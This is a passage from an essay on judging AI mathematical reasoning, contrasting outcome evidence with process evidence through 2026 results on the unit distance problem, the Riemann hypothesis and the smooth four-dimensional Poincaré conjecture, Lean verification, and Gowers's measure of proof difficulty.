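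OpenAI's much larger release of October 2026 is easier to grade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI included complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, but included prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten. About 156 results therefore reach Level 2 as proofs, and ten reach Level 1 as records of a search. Lean can't check whether the formal statements match the original problems, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that they did.

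### The case for judging by outcomes

People who need a problem solved have little reason to care which level the evidence reaches, as long as the answer is right. The results of 2026 include right answers to questions that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. The usual objection to outcome scores, that the model may have seen the answers in training, doesn't apply to these results because open problems have no published solutions.

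The unit distance problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart when one places n points in a plane. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A finer grid does better. On a grid of whole-number points, a circle of radius 5 around any point passes through 12 others, such as the one 3 across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts all 12 at distance 1, which gives about 6n pairs, since each pair has two ends. In 1946, Erdős used larger radii of this kind to reach

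n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement.

The OpenAI model proved Erdős wrong. For infinitely many values of n, its construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a series of increasingly complicated number systems. Noga Alon, a leading researcher in combinatorial geometry, believes that everyone in the field had thought about the problem.

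Results on two even more famous conjectures followed. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. In December, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The disproof gives a space that can be deformed continuously, but not smoothly, into the four-dimensional sphere.

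Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defends judging models by such results. He told Quanta Magazine that the company wants models that "solve problems that matter" and speed up research. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, partly agrees. She compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. Biologists can use its predictions even though nobody understands the statistical associations behind them.

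Tal Linzen's demand that a system apply an algorithm reliably also largely concerns outcomes. Testers can measure reliability by giving a system many problems of the same kind and counting its errors, without reading its trace. But a single spectacular success is weak evidence of reliability, and so is a list of successes that omits the failures. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof, made this point in May, when OpenAI hadn't said how often its model produced proofs that turned out to be wrong.

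### What a proof settles

Anyone with the right training can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Nine mathematicians did this for an AI model's proof on the unit distance problem in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They also changed the argument. The model had used many primes, each to the first power, but Sawin saw that a single prime raised to a high power was enough. Both versions prove that Erdős was wrong, but the single-prime version doesn't resemble what the model wrote.

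Two Lean versions of the proof followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that translated it into 14,831 lines of Lean, taking two older theorems from the literature. A separate program, Aleph Prover, needed about 33,000 lines and relied on the same two theorems. Neither check depends on how the model found the argument, whether by careful search or by luck.

The separation is sharper in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code and that two organisations that support Lean endorsed the proof the next day, too soon for anyone to have read it all. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) puts its length at more than 250,000 pages and notes that it came without a written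 paper. Lean can establish that the steps are correct even if no person has followed the whole argument.

The disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture came with two separate arguments. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that one uses objects called monopoles and has a Lean proof. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison helped to invent, and had no Lean proof when the papers appeared. Morrison joked that it might therefore be nonsense, and invited others to help formalise it. The conjecture is false whether or not the second argument holds up. The Lean proof establishes only one counterexample, while the papers extend the result to infinitely many (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026).

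A checked proof therefore shows that its conclusion is true, but not how the system reached it. The chain of thought sometimes helps explain that. For example, the proof doesn't explain why the model built its number systems in steps of degree three, when steps of degree two turned out to be slightly simpler. Alon and colleagues found a line in the chain of thought about possible "nuisances" with degree two. That concern may explain the choice, if the chain of thought accurately reflects the model's reasoning.

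Credit also depends on how a result was reached. Wood notes that the model's paper leaves out earlier work with closely related ideas. Mathematicians expect one another to cite work that influenced them, so if a human author had left out this work, they would assume the author didn't know about it. They can't assume this about a model that has probably trained on most of the literature. Based on the chain of thought, Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the model probably used papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. If so, those three deserve some of the credit, although this doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

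### Is a new proof evidence of search?

The model can't have recalled the entire unit distance proof, so it must have put the argument together from smaller pieces. It could have done this either by adapting each step to the last or by making many independent attempts until one worked.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist and another of the nine, took the second possibility seriously. At first he mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, which he expected to need a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky. He adds that he isn't saying this is what happened.

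He also describes an informal measure of how hard a proof is to find. Suppose k is the number of bits in the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. The difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible sets. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be "look for a counterexample", which takes one bit, though it is worth more because hardly anyone expected one to exist. A later hint, which Sawin suggested, is to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspects that the full set of hints is fairly short.

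His measure can help identify when a new proof is good evidence of search. If ten bits of hints are enough, there are only 1,024 possible sets of hints to try, and a system could find the right one without learning anything from its failures. With forty bits, there are about a trillion. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the October results took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. Even if an attempt took only 1,000 tokens, 20 million would allow 20,000 attempts, enough to cover about 14 bits. A proof that needs many more bits than that is unlikely to come from blind guessing, unless training has made the model much more likely than an expert to come up with the right ideas.

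Nobody has measured k for any of these proofs, and t matters too. Even if the model picks the right main idea by luck, it still has to work out the details, and each calculation depends on earlier ones. Luck in finding examples also can't explain most of the October results, since only 21% of them are counterexamples.

The most direct evidence about the unit distance search comes from Arul Shankar, who read the model's chain of thought. He reports that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample. It ran quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically towards the proof once it reached the crucial one. This sounds like search with backtracking, but Gowers cautions that much more "actual thought" could lie behind each written step.

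Sawin explains that the most natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one richer number system and use more and more of its points. This gives exactly Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks, so there is no sign that changing the system helps. A search that kept only what had some immediate benefit would have dropped the idea of changing systems. Jacob Tsimerman had worked briefly on the problem and thought of increasing the degree, but found the prospect "very scary". He suggests that AI systems have an edge because they can persist in difficult areas without getting overwhelmed. The model may have needed that persistence here, which is compatible with a search that had little guidance for part of the way.

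In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Bubeck said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". That fits Subbarao Kambhampati's idea that models retrieve and combine familiar pieces, but it isn't evidence that the model didn't search, since the Logic Theorist searched using only axioms, theorems and methods its programmers had given it.

It is harder to say who or what did the searching for the Riemann hypothesis proof. Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is strong evidence that the two of them searched together, but weaker evidence about Claude alone. Mitchell and Kambhampati both note that ordinary software often guides a model and checks its output, which raises the same difficulty. OpenAI says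 the model that produced the unit distance result had no special system for searching through proof strategies, so that result is better evidence about a model by itself.

### What process evidence adds

A user with a new problem usually wants to know whether the system will solve it, but past scores can be a poor guide. Suppose two models each solve 80% of a set of logic problems, all of which take eleven steps. The first gets each step right 98% of the time. The second can't handle case splits, which a fifth of the problems require, but otherwise makes no mistakes.

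| Next test | Model that slips | Model that can't split cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problems | 80% | 80% |
| Twice as many steps | 64% | 80% |
| Same length, half need case splits | 80% | 50% |

The original scores don't show this difference. A tester could find it from the answers alone, but would have to think of sorting the problems by case splits. Reading a few failed traces would probably suggest that idea, if the traces showed where the models went wrong.

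Mitchell's group found that reasoning models did very well on a set of visual puzzles by using shortcuts the researchers called "surface-level". A high score obtained this way gives little reason to expect the models to succeed on puzzles where the shortcuts don't work.

Knowing why a system fails also helps people fix it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the remedy should match the kind of error. For instance, sampling more answers reduces random variation but leaves any error that the answers share. Taking the most common answer would therefore help the model that slips but not the one that can't split cases. The paper also warns that a visible trace doesn't show that a system can control its own work, which requires some way to check steps, go back or decline to answer.

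Evidence of how a model reached its answer matters most when nobody can check the answer. If a model predicts that a new tax will halve smoking within ten years, a minister can't wait ten years before deciding and has to judge the argument. Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason" partly so that people can trust models outside fields like mathematics and programming.

The argument for process evidence is strongest in fields where answers can't be checked, but testers also have the poorest tools for collecting it there. Lean can't check an argument about smoking, and the language models that could judge it often miss gaps in reasoning even in school mathematics. Step checks are excellent in mathematics, but a checked proof already establishes the conclusion. Still, when an answer can't be checked, even an imperfect check on the argument is better than none.

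### What process tests cost

The leading companies withhold their models' raw chains of thought, so outsiders can't verify the steps. As a result, a small open-weight model with checked traces can reach a higher level than a far more capable closed one. The levels are based on evidence rather than ability, but readers of a league table could easily confuse the two.

The secrecy also weakens Nwadike and colleagues' case for written traces. They favor traces partly because outsiders can't look inside the best models, but outsiders can't see those models' full traces either. Outsiders can see only finished proofs, programs and some logs of tool calls.

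Process tests also favour systems that write out their steps. The recurrent network that planned its Sokoban moves internally would get Level 0, while a system that wrote an equivalent plan in words could get Level 2, even though both would be searching. If customers or regulators began to demand a high level, developers would have a reason to train models to write tidy traces. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed that such training can make traces less informative. Pradeep Dasigi, who helped train open reasoning models at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, worries instead that researchers may be leaving other opportunities unexplored. Quanta Magazine, which reported his comment, links this to treating chains of thought too reverently.

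### Does the definition decide the question in advance?

Under the search definition, a system that answers from memory or association isn't reasoning, so no experiment could show that it is. Critics can fairly object that this settles by definition a question that evidence should decide.

It is normal in testing to stipulate what a term means. Doctors can agree to call 38 °C a fever without settling what makes people ill. Nwadike and colleagues call their definition "evaluation-oriented", and it does no harm if testers use it only to decide what to measure.

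The definition of reasoning as search causes trouble when people use it to classify a system before examining how the system works. Nwadike and colleagues discuss grokking, in which a neural network does badly on new examples for a long time, then starts to get them right after further training. They treat this as a special case of comprehension, or learned association, and say it shouldn't be confused with reasoning. But the network may have learned a procedure with intermediate steps, and calling it comprehension in advance makes that question look settled when researchers can still investigate it.

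Nwadike and colleagues examine other people's requirements for reasoning more carefully than their own requirement of search. Some researchers say that reasoning needs a world model, an internal representation that a system can use to simulate what would happen. Nwadike and colleagues reply that this confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. A critic could similarly object that the search requirement confuses how someone finds a conclusion with whether the premises support it.

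The opposite mistake, crediting a program with an ability because of what its parts are called, is at least as common. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", his name for labels such as UNDERSTAND that programmers gave to parts of their programs. He suggested calling such a part G0034 instead, then trying to convince people that G0034 does some of what understanding requires. Quanta Magazine applies the complaint to terms like "reasoning model" and "chain of thought", which suggest that the text a model produces records a line of thought before anyone has tested whether it does.

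McDermott's advice applies to both sides of this argument. If we call the process behind the unit distance proof by a neutral name such as G0034, it is still worth asking whether the model dropped its early ideas because of what it had found, and whether it would have noticed if the final construction had failed. OpenAI could investigate both questions by editing the full trace and letting the model continue.
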